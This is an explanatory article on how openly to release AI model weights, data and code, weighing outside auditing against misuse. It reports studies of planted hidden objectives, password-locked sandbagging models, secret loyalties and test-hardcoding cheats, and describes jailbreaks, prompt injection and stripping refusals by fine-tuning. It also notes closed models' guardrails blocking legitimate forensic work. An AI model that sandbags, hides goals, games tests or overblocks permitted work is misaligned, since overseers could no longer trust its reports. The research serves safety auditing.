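# Transparency and security in releasing machine learning model weights and internals

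## The parts of a model, the kinds of access and the attackers

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers produced by training rather than from instructions written by a programmer. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use billions of these numbers to predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The organisation that trains a model can publish the numbers for anyone to copy, together with the data and code that produced them, or it can keep everything on its own servers and sell access to the model's answers.

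Outsiders who have access to more of a model can check more of its developer's claims about it. They can also remove its protections, copy it, or search it for weaknesses to use against other people. Researchers have argued since 2019 over how to weigh these benefits and risks, and by 2026 governments had joined the debate.

### What a developer can publish

People speak of "releasing a model" as if it were one object. OECD's *AI openness*, an article on a report for policymakers, divides a model into code, documentation and data, each of which a developer can open or restrict separately. A slightly finer list is more useful for thinking about attackers:

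- The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which together determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.
- The training data is everything the model learned from. Most of it is text for the long first stage (pretraining), and the rest consists of much smaller sets of worked examples and preference judgements that turn a text predictor into an assistant.
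- The training code, or pipeline, covers filtering the data, training the model and testing it. Settings, logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training) sometimes come with it.
- The raw outputs include the logits, which are the scores a language model gives to every possible next token before the software picks one, and the reasoning text that many models produce ahead of an answer. A hosted service can show these or hide them.
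- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the host puts in front of the user's words. Safeguards are anything meant to stop harmful use, whether refusals trained into the weights or filters that the host runs around the model.
- Test results are the developer's own measurements of what the model can do, where it fails and how well the safeguards held.

Three terms cover most of the combinations. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or that of a chosen host. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whatever else its developer withholds. A fully transparent model comes with its weights, its training code and all or most of its training data. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, a paper from ETH Zurich, sorted the models of October 2026 along these lines:

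| Published | Withheld | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Weights, data, code | OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude |
| Weights | Data, code | DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 |
| Weights, data | Code | Zyphra's Zamba2 |
| Weights, code | Data | Spain's ALIA |
| Weights, data, code | Little or nothing | Ai2's OLMo, Switzerland's Apertus 1.5 |

They found no notable model whose developer published the data or code but kept the weights closed. The criteria for the bottom row are also looser than they appear. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 qualifies even though NVIDIA held back data it had no right to redistribute. A developer can also qualify by publishing a precise list of web addresses instead of the text itself, even though the pages may change or disappear.

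The phrase "open source" hides most of these differences. Most of the frontier models people call open source come without their training data or pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. A single company may also publish the weights of some models and withhold others. OpenAI keeps GPT-5's weights private, but in August 2025 it published the weights of its GPT-OSS family.

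A published model may still be too expensive for many people to run. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that in early 2025, running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on one's own machines took at least eight NVIDIA H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 without servers. That minimum assumed the weights were in a reduced-precision format. At the original precision, with the longest inputs the model accepts, it took twelve chips and about $300,000. A small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 (trained on R1's outputs) runs on a personal computer. The cost of running large models keeps out university researchers as well as petty criminals, but less than the purchase price suggests, since anyone can rent the same chips by the hour.

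### Published, or shown to an auditor

Black-box access lets someone only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, typically the probabilities of the next token. White-box access lets them read and run the weights, inspect the model's internal activity and retrain it. The terms come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out which tests each kind allows. An examiner with black-box access can run standard test questions and search for prompts that make the model misbehave. Only white-box access lets the examiner compute gradients (how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output), study the internal mechanisms, or try fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples to change the model's behaviour.

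Casper and colleagues use a separate term, "outside-the-box" access, for access to documents, training data, source code and the developer's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead counts the training procedure and the source code as part of white-box access, so a reader cannot tell from the label alone what an auditor saw. The same paper ranks access as stronger the closer it brings the auditor to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, leaving resources aside. That ability is roughly why auditors want strong access and why developers hesitate to grant it.

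Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets white-box access to it, but a developer can also give white-box access to a few named people without publishing anything. Casper and colleagues describe how auditors could run any analysis they like on a model through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. Zingg and colleagues imagine a country that requires an official audit of every language model before its citizens may use it. A fully transparent release would satisfy that law. A closed model might too, if its developer opened it to the auditor alone and allowed unannounced checks that the model on sale was the one that passed, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

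The reliability of an evaluator's findings depends on more than access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what an evaluator gets into access to the model, information about it, and time. Time can be the most limited of the three. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

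### Four adversaries

Whether a disclosure helps or hurts depends on who is attacking, and Zingg and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker.

A user at inference time, when the finished model is running, can attack through the model's inputs. They might jailbreak the model by phrasing a request so that it gives weapon instructions it would normally refuse to give. Or they might hide instructions on a product page so that someone else's AI shopping assistant buys the more expensive item. An outside poisoner posts text on sites where developers collect training data, hoping to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Poisoners can also tamper with the weights of a popular open model and offer them on a lookalike website.

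A malicious insider works for the developer and has access to the data, the code or the weights, but has to get past code review and pre-release tests. A malicious developer controls everything and wants to release a model that passes audits while acting against its users, for example by secretly sending their data to the developer.

Publishing a model's weights protects customers who run their own copy against a dishonest developer, because they know that nobody has swapped in a different model. It also lets someone who wants to build a weapon train away the model's refusals, and it gives a poisoner a model to tamper with. Publishing the training code lets reviewers spot an insider who has rigged the order in which the model sees its data, but it also shows an outside poisoner which filter the poisoned text has to get past.

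The fourfold list has two problems. It defines the inference-time user as someone who influences the model only through inputs, which stops being true once that person has the weights. It also leaves out attackers who want the model itself, such as a thief or a competitor who wants to copy it. Charnock and colleagues do count weight theft and reverse engineering among the risks of deeper access. These may be the biggest worry for the developer of a closed model, whereas an open-weight developer has already released what a thief would take.

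### What would the key be?

Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in computer security, is usually stated today as follows: a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key, a short secret that its owner can replace if it leaks. Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing on military ciphers in 1883, held that a system must not require secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used".

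Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that hiding a design can make an attacker's job harder. They object to relying on it, because the hiding gives a false sense of security and keeps away the outsiders who would have found the flaws. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) gives practical reasons why a model's secrecy is hard to count on. An insider can leak the model, or someone with a device that runs it can extract it from the device's software. Even if the model stays hidden, an attacker can build an imitation, find inputs that fool the imitation and try them on the original. This often works because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

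The weights are the obvious candidate for a language model's equivalent of a cryptographic key, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) more or less treats them as one. It treats recovering a model's weights from its answers as similar to a chosen-plaintext attack, in which a codebreaker picks messages, sees them in encrypted form and works out the key. If the weights are the key, a developer can publish the training code and keep only the weights secret.

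Weights differ from cryptographic keys in ways that limit the comparison. Cryptographers design ciphers so that the output reveals nothing about the key, but developers design models to give accurate answers, which carry information about the weights. A leaked key is also easy to replace, while replacing leaked weights takes another training run. Most importantly, the weights are both the design and the product that need protecting, whereas a key does nothing on its own.

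One could instead call the weights the design, in which case the model should stay safe even when an attacker has them. But if the fear is that somebody will ask the model for help with a weapon, honest users no longer have any secret that the attacker lacks. Both sides can therefore cite Kerckhoffs, and his principle does not settle the argument. It is more useful for smaller parts, such as filters and system prompts. One that works only as long as attackers have not read it is a weak safeguard, and its developer should plan for it to leak.

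Training data adds a complication that Hall and colleagues think is new to security. The design of ordinary software is separate from the private data it processes. But a trained model's behaviour depends on its training data, so nobody can fully disclose the model's design without also disclosing that data.

### Release goes one way

Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out. If the host of a closed model discovers a fault, it can add a filter, switch to a corrected version or ban a customer. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people install it. Zingg and colleagues add that people misusing the old version have no reason to install the new one. They conclude that a developer has to test a model before release on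 the assumption that somebody will tamper with it.

The same permanence attracts many users. A government or hospital that holds its own copy can keep using it even if the supplier, or the supplier's government, decides to cut off access. As an example of this risk, Zingg and colleagues cite the export controls that the United States temporarily placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

The asymmetry gives a developer who is unsure a reason to wait, since waiting keeps both options open. The strength of that reason depends on what others do in the meantime, as OpenAI found in 2019.

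### From GPT-2 to the gradient

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear of fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released the model in stages. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights, immediately, followed by the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.5 billion version after nine months, and it watched for misuse between releases. From the start, it also distinguished between publishing a model and showing it to chosen examiners, giving four research groups early access to the larger versions under a legal agreement or through a secure interface.

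OpenAI found some talk of misuse on public forums but little sign of anyone acting on it. This was reassuring about amateurs but provided almost no evidence about states or organised criminals, who, as OpenAI acknowledged in its report, do not plan on public forums. Meanwhile, students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. A student in Munich also made a replica but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. OpenAI eventually concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer an option, because it had already described the model and motivated people could reproduce it. The delay had allowed time to prepare, but probably could not have achieved more.

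Staging also fails if the later stages escape early. In 2022 the company Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later. The example comes from Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Irene Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report and since moved to the model-hosting company Hugging Face, proposed to replace the choice between open and closed with six levels:

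- fully closed, like Google's Imagen when Google announced it
- staged, like GPT-2
- hosted on the developer's own servers behind a simple interface, like the image generator Midjourney
- available through an API, an interface for other people's programs, like GPT-3
- downloadable, but with some parts missing, such as the training data
- fully open, like BLOOM, which a network of over 1,000 researchers built in public

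Moving down the list makes outside audits easier and risks harder to control. Solaiman also found that closed or limited releases of language models had become more common after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies. That no longer describes the market by number of models, since the OECD article reports that over half of the foundation models offered commercially in 2025 were open-weight.

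The gradient gave people terms for releases between fully open and fully closed, but it puts every release on a single scale, which doesn't fit the parts of a model well. Staged release is a schedule rather than a level of access, and GPT-2, which was released in stages, ended up downloadable. There is also no obvious way to rank ALIA, whose code is published but whose data is withheld, against Zamba2, whose data is published but whose code is withheld. Zingg and colleagues propose that developers and users judge the weights, data and pipeline separately. They suggest that a mixture, such as open weights and code with closed data, may serve some purposes better than full openness or full closure.

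## What outside examiners learn from weights that they cannot learn from answers

An examiner who can only send questions to a model learns how it answers those questions. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so a thousand good answers do not rule out a bad answer to the next question. Charnock and colleagues say this is why evaluators with black-box access struggle to reach high confidence. The evaluators' results depend on which prompting techniques they used.

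In 2024, Casper and colleagues made the full case against relying on black-box audits, in which auditors can only query a model and see its answers. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had received little more than this access. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can prove a failure exists by finding one bad answer, but cannot rule out failures with any finite number of good ones. Black-box auditors also cannot study the parts of a system separately, so when a hosted chatbot refuses a request, they cannot tell whether the refusal comes from the weights or from a filter around them. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers helps little, because a language model's explanation often does not match how it produced the answer.

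When Google lobbied the European Union over its draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code.

### What the weights allow

Suppose an examiner wants to know whether any prompt can make a model comply with a dangerous request. They add filler tokens to the request and pick the opening words of a compliant answer as the target. Software then uses the gradient to suggest changes to the filler that might make the target more likely. The examiner tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. The result often looks like gibberish, and someone writing prompts by hand would almost never find it.

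Gradient methods dominate research on attacking image models, because a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Text changes in whole tokens, so the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of a change. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some gradient-free methods are competitive for language models. They recommend using both kinds of method, since the two tend to find different failures.

Examiners can also alter the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between input and output, without changing the input. Some faults, such as a backdoor with an unusual trigger, are easier to provoke this way than by finding the right words. If a model still behaves well when its internal activity is altered, that is stronger evidence of safety than good answers to ordinary prompts, although the 2024 experiments that supported this used image models.

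An examiner can read a model's internal activity by training a probe, which is a small classifier. They record the activity while the model processes two kinds of text, such as true and false statements, and train the probe to tell the recordings apart. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that may flatter its users' political views. A black-box auditor can only look for flattery in the model's answers. An auditor with the weights can check whether any probe can tell conservative from liberal users by the model's internal activity. If none can, the model probably lacks the information it would need to tailor its answers. However, a probe can also fail because the probe itself is poor, even when the model has that information.

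Fine-tuning can reveal a model's hidden abilities. Training a model to refuse certain requests often hides the relevant knowledge without removing it. A handful of examples is too few to teach expertise, so a model that gives expert answers after further training on them must have had most of the knowledge already. A developer can offer fine-tuning through its service without handing over the weights, which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box access.

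Downloaded weights stay the same, so a second team can repeat an earlier experiment on exactly the same model years later. The host of a closed model can update it between two tests, and outside examiners then do not know whether a changed result comes from the model or from the test.

### Searching for planted faults

Casper and colleagues based their argument on earlier research and ran no experiments. Testing that argument requires models with known faults, so researchers plant faults in models and see who can find them.

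In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective, which was to score well with the system that graded its answers in training, whether or not the answers were good. Four teams with different kinds of access to the model then examined it without knowing what to look for. Three teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026). Lamerton and Roger add in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) that tools for reading the model's internal activity could recover the objective, while direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill. The study also included no models specially prepared without a hidden objective, so it hardly tested whether the teams would raise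 false alarms.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute game about sandbagging, which means scoring below one's real ability on a test. Sandbagging matters because developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly from tests of its dangerous abilities. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which performed badly unless the input contained a "password". One of these, code-named Cedar, was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on a wide range of tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its password was a change in the indentation of the tool descriptions from four spaces to two. The remaining three models did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to make them look suspicious.

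A blue team of similar size then had to say which models were sandbagging. It had the weights of all five models from the start, but the rules limited what it could do with them. In the first phase, which lasted 160 person-hours, the blue team read transcripts, tried different prompts and ran probes for deception. In the second, which lasted 80, it could also fine-tune the models. The percentages show how strongly it suspected each one:

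| Model | What it was | Suspicion after phase one | Suspicion after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded with layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

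To win, the blue team had to estimate at least a 90% chance of sandbagging for each sandbagger and at most 50% for each honest model. This rule probably pushed its estimates towards the extremes. It classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

Nobody detected Cedar's deception from the transcripts, because its mistakes were the kind that a weaker model really makes. Prompting didn't reveal it either, since many prompts raised the scores of honest models as much as Cedar's or more. But the probes showed high deception scores for Cedar across many tests, and no other model's scores were as consistently high. The blue team saw this but did not trust it, partly because double negatives triggered the same probes in Baobab and Oak.

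Fine-tuning settled whether Cedar was hiding its ability. The blue team trained it repeatedly on a single correct solution written by a stronger model, and its accuracy jumped above even its score with the password. After the game, the researchers found that the same method raised Oak's score on hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, a gain the blue team had run out of time to discover. But Baobab, an honest model, also gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the blue team continued to suspect it.

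The game showed which methods worked, although it did not compare a team that had the weights with one that did not. Prompting and reading transcripts misled the blue team, and an outsider could have done the prompting and most of the reading through a hosted service. Fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability every time, but it was less reliable as proof that a model was hiding anything. An examiner who only wants to know how dangerous a model could become can use the recovered score without determining whether the model hid the ability.

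This result warrants caution because password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons, and a single blue team cannot provide reliable error rates. In an easier practice round, black-box methods caught one of two sandbagging models in 40 person-hours, with no false alarms.

The institute published its models, so other researchers could use them. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several planted sandbaggers, including Cedar and Oak, and to ordinary models. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely answered yes to three questions and Llama 3.1 8B to six, while Google's Gemma 3 27B and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models got all 11 right. An admission from one of these Llama models is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging.

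Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on many more models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit to it, which produced 56 models. An AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

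Using ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. In that tool, a second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued each one as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The next two tools also worked through text alone and reached 53.2% and 51.6%. One made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the other forced the first words of its reply.

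Tools that read or altered internal activity did worse. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against admissions, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. One tool pushed the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, and success fell to 22.3% because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

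In one group, for example, the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation through chat in only 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into parts that people can label, raised this to 8 runs. Forcing the first words of the model's replies raised it to 15.

These results count against the idea that looking inside a model is always the better way to audit it. They are weaker evidence for black-box access, because the three best tools require control over the exact text that reaches the model, including the markers that separate the speakers. Anyone who has the weights has that control, but a chat service can withhold it. AuditBench also left out fine-tuning, the method that caught Cedar. The agent underused the tools it had, never trying the simpler version of the text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. On the other hand, planted behaviours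 may leave unusually readable traces inside a model, in which case the test was easier for white-box tools than a real audit would be.

Black-box methods do worst when the fault is narrow. Lamerton and Roger planted in a model a loyalty to one politician that appeared only with users who held certain extreme views. Five black-box techniques failed to detect it unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about.

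An examiner who has the weights still has reason to test the model by asking it questions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that black-box results faithfully reflect how a system behaves in practice, and that the same test works on models of any design. Examiners also need to check conclusions drawn from internal activity against what the model does.

### How much of a book is in the model

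In dozens of American lawsuits, authors and publishers say that language models store copies of their works, and developers answer that the models contain only statistical patterns. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured what 14 models had retained of 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used for training.

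They took 100 consecutive tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50 and calculated how likely it was to produce exactly the next 50. Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so the probability of the whole passage is a product of 50 numbers:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token after the opening, p₂ that of the second given the opening and the first, and so on. Their product, p, shrinks quickly. If every correct token has a 90% chance, the model reproduces the passage only about once in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

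They then moved ten characters along, calculated p again, and repeated this to the end of the book, which takes about 27,000 steps for *The Great Gatsby*. Their final figure, coverage, is the share of a book's characters that fall within the second half of at least one memorised passage.

Passing the threshold would mean little if ordinary prose often did so, so the researchers ran the same procedure on books the models could not have trained on. In a novel published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed. No other passage reached even 10⁻¹³%. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on a book from the collection. Only famous quotations that circulate widely online passed.

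Most models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Coverage was still 43% when counting only passages that the model would reproduce in at least half of attempts. For *Sandman Slim*, coverage stayed below 0.4% for every model, although its author, Richard Kadrey, is a named plaintiff in a suit against Meta. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages, so an average over the whole collection would have hidden this variation.

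The researchers then tried to recover the whole of *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and generated the rest with a method that tracks several likely continuations at once, adding chapter headings where the output would otherwise have ended. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

An examiner cannot repeat the main measurement through a service that returns only text, because the output does not include the 50 probabilities. With the weights, the examiner can get all 50 from a single pass of the 100 tokens through the model, without generating any text. Without the weights, the examiner would have to request the passage repeatedly and count how often the model reproduced it. A passage right at the threshold appears once in 1,000 attempts on average, so the examiner might make 1,000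 attempts at each step through *The Great Gatsby*. That would take about 27 million requests for one short novel and one model, and a reliable estimate would need many more. The host could also filter out text that it recognises from a book.

The examiner needs only the model's scores for this measurement, not its weights. A host could provide these scores by returning the probability of every token in a text the examiner supplies.

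The findings do not fully support either side in court. Cooper and colleagues think that Llama 3.1 70B could legally be a derivative work of *Harry Potter*, and damages can reach $150,000 per infringed work. But memorisation varies so much from book to book that they doubt authors can bring a class action over it. A company that publishes weights also distributes any copies they contain and lets everyone prove the copies are there. Copyright law could therefore treat an open-weight model more harshly than a closed one that has memorised just as much. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for that difference, though they would not protect every open-weight model regardless of how its developer trained it.

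### Checking that it is the same model

Customers of a closed model have to trust that the service runs the model it advertises. A host that wanted to save money could quietly answer some requests with a smaller model. Zingg and colleagues list two checks available to customers, rerunning public benchmarks and behavioural fingerprinting, which compares the service's answers to selected prompts with those expected from the genuine model. Both checks are statistical, so they may miss a small enough change.

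The check is much simpler for someone who downloads the weights. The developer publishes a hash, a short string calculated from the file that in practice changes if even one weight does, and the user recalculates it from the downloaded file. A matching hash proves that the user has the file the developer published. It does not show how the developer made that file, or what a cloud company is running under the same name. Customers who rent an open-weight model from such a company must still compare answers, but they can generate the genuine model's answers on their own machine.

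A local copy also lets outsiders check a developer's benchmark scores. They can repeat the test on the model the developer says it used, change the prompts and settings, and write new questions of the same difficulty. If the score falls sharply on the new questions, the original score may have been high because the training data included the test questions. Confirming this usually requires access to the training data. People can rerun benchmarks on a closed model too, but only on the version the host is serving at the time.

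Examiners cannot confirm every claim about a product from its weights. If a developer says that its chatbot blocks requests for weapon instructions, and the blocking depends on filters that are not in the published file, examiners have to test the hosted service.

### Who can read weights, and how well

Few outsiders can use these methods on the strongest closed models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion, although some companies have begun to plan for auditors who work inside them. When something goes wrong, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the investigator with white-box access is typically the model's owner, while a regulator who arrives later sees only inputs, outputs and other outward behaviour unless the owner cooperates.

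Independent researchers therefore do much of this work on open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release let outsiders do safety research on a model near the frontier. The paper also cites estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, so some problems may appear in closed models before outsiders can study them.

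Examiners also need the skill and computers to use the weights. Although the UK blue team came from organisations that specialise in this work, it set aside the one tool that was right about Cedar in the first phase. Casper and colleagues note that finding good settings for fine-tuning can take weeks or months of testing, which is why auditors also want the developer's code. The measurements of memorised books used 394 days of processing time on graphics chips. AI agents may eventually make the work cheaper, but Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their white-box tools in several stages before their agent could use it.

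Even specialists cannot read weights the way a programmer reads code. Zingg and colleagues observe that the weights have no clear link to what a model will do, and a malicious developer can plant a backdoor that inspection misses. Researchers have worked out in detail how networks perform some simple tasks, but doing this for everything a large model does remains an open problem. A partial reading can be accurate and still not help an examiner find a problem. One of the AuditBench models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder correctly identified internal activity related to the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent read this, asked the model some general questions about puzzles and coding, and failed to find the cheating.

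## What attackers gain from published weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can do anything to the model that an examiner can, including retraining it. They can also run it on a machine where nobody else sees the prompts.

### Safeguards that stay with the host

A company that hosts a model can protect it with measures outside the model. It can filter requests and answers, check who its customers are, limit how many requests they send and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. In 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. It could do this because the conversations passed through a system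 it controlled.

A developer can publish filters together with the weights. Casper and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on open-weight models, think this is worth doing but note that anyone who runs the model can trivially switch the filters off. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the open-weight developer Z.AI, accept that the developer cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. A hosted service can mark its text and images as AI-generated, but someone with a local copy can run it without the marking or train the marking out of the weights.

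A hosted model may still lack effective safeguards. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot had released the model but was still planning to publish the weights, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or from helping with offensive hacking.

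The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on the exploit test, against Kimi K3's 32.2%. But the institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum capability, and the public versions have those safeguards on. A criminal would therefore be choosing between a stronger model with system-level safeguards and a weaker one without them.

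The same safeguards can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the model-hosting company Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face tried to reverse-engineer the attack with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' guardrails misclassified this work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models for part of its investigation.

Hardware limits who can exploit missing safeguards. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Their argument is more convincing for running a model than for retraining it, since one group can retrain the model and share the result with everyone else.

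### Removing trained refusals

A model's tendency to refuse requests is stored in its weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too. By 2023 researchers had shown that a little retraining could remove it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Arditi and colleagues removed it permanently by editing the weights directly, without any training. It remained unclear how much ability a model keeps afterwards, which matters because a model that answers every request but has lost its knowledge of chemistry is of little use to someone making a weapon.

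Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured both things in two families of models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated what a model could contribute to an attack by multiplying two scores:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction and hacking that the model answers correctly. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model goes along with. The safety gap is the product of accuracy and compliance after someone has removed the safeguards, minus the same product before.

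The original Llama 3 models typically complied with less than 5% of requests about biological weapons. After their safeguards were removed, they complied with up to 95%. The harmful retraining used only 51 example requests with answers. The models kept the knowledge they had refused to share, and their accuracy hardly changed, ranging from about 55% for the smallest model (1 billion weights) to about 85% for the largest (405 billion).

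This also explains why the gap grows with size. When two models both go from 5% compliance to 95%, the score of a model with 55% accuracy rises from about 0.03 to 0.52, while the score of one with 85% accuracy rises from about 0.04 to 0.81. The two look almost equally safe before anyone tampers with them, so a developer who tests only the finished product will miss the difference. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

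This took little computing by the standards of AI development. The toolkit can strip models of up to about 300 billion weights on a single machine with eight H100 chips, and editing takes less computing than retraining because it involves no training. Editing also did less damage. Edited models answered trivia questions about as well as the originals, while another AI model rated the retrained models' answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller losses in larger models.

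The formula is a rough substitute for a direct test, which would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one would itself be risky. If models are worse at dangerous tasks than at harmless questions on the same subject, the formula exaggerates the danger. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, also broke the pattern by complying with far more dangerous requests than related models did, even before anyone had tampered with it.

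*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether they were compliant, specific and convincing. For each pairing, the researchers kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Every model had at least one such result above 0.74, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist attack, although methods for training such resistance are still developing.

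Without the limit on lost ability, some tampered models appeared very harmful but had lost much of the competence that would make their answers useful. The 21 models had at most 8 billion weights each, so the Llama results above are better evidence about large models.

A model that stops refusing does not always give a harmful answer, so a compliance rate of 95% does not mean that 95% of the answers would help an attacker. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained Llama models on an ordinary set of instructions. They used one automatic judge to detect refusals and another to detect harmful content. The models complied more often than they produced anything harmful, and in the smallest model, harmful answers generally became rarer during training while compliance rose.

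Retraining can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026), a method that used 1,000 harmless examples lowered the safety scores of open models by more than 60% on average. It also weakened three closed models, which outsiders can retrain only through a service the developer allows. The host of such a service would find nothing harmful if it screened the training examples, but unlike the publisher of an open model, it can still monitor the retrained model or shut it down.

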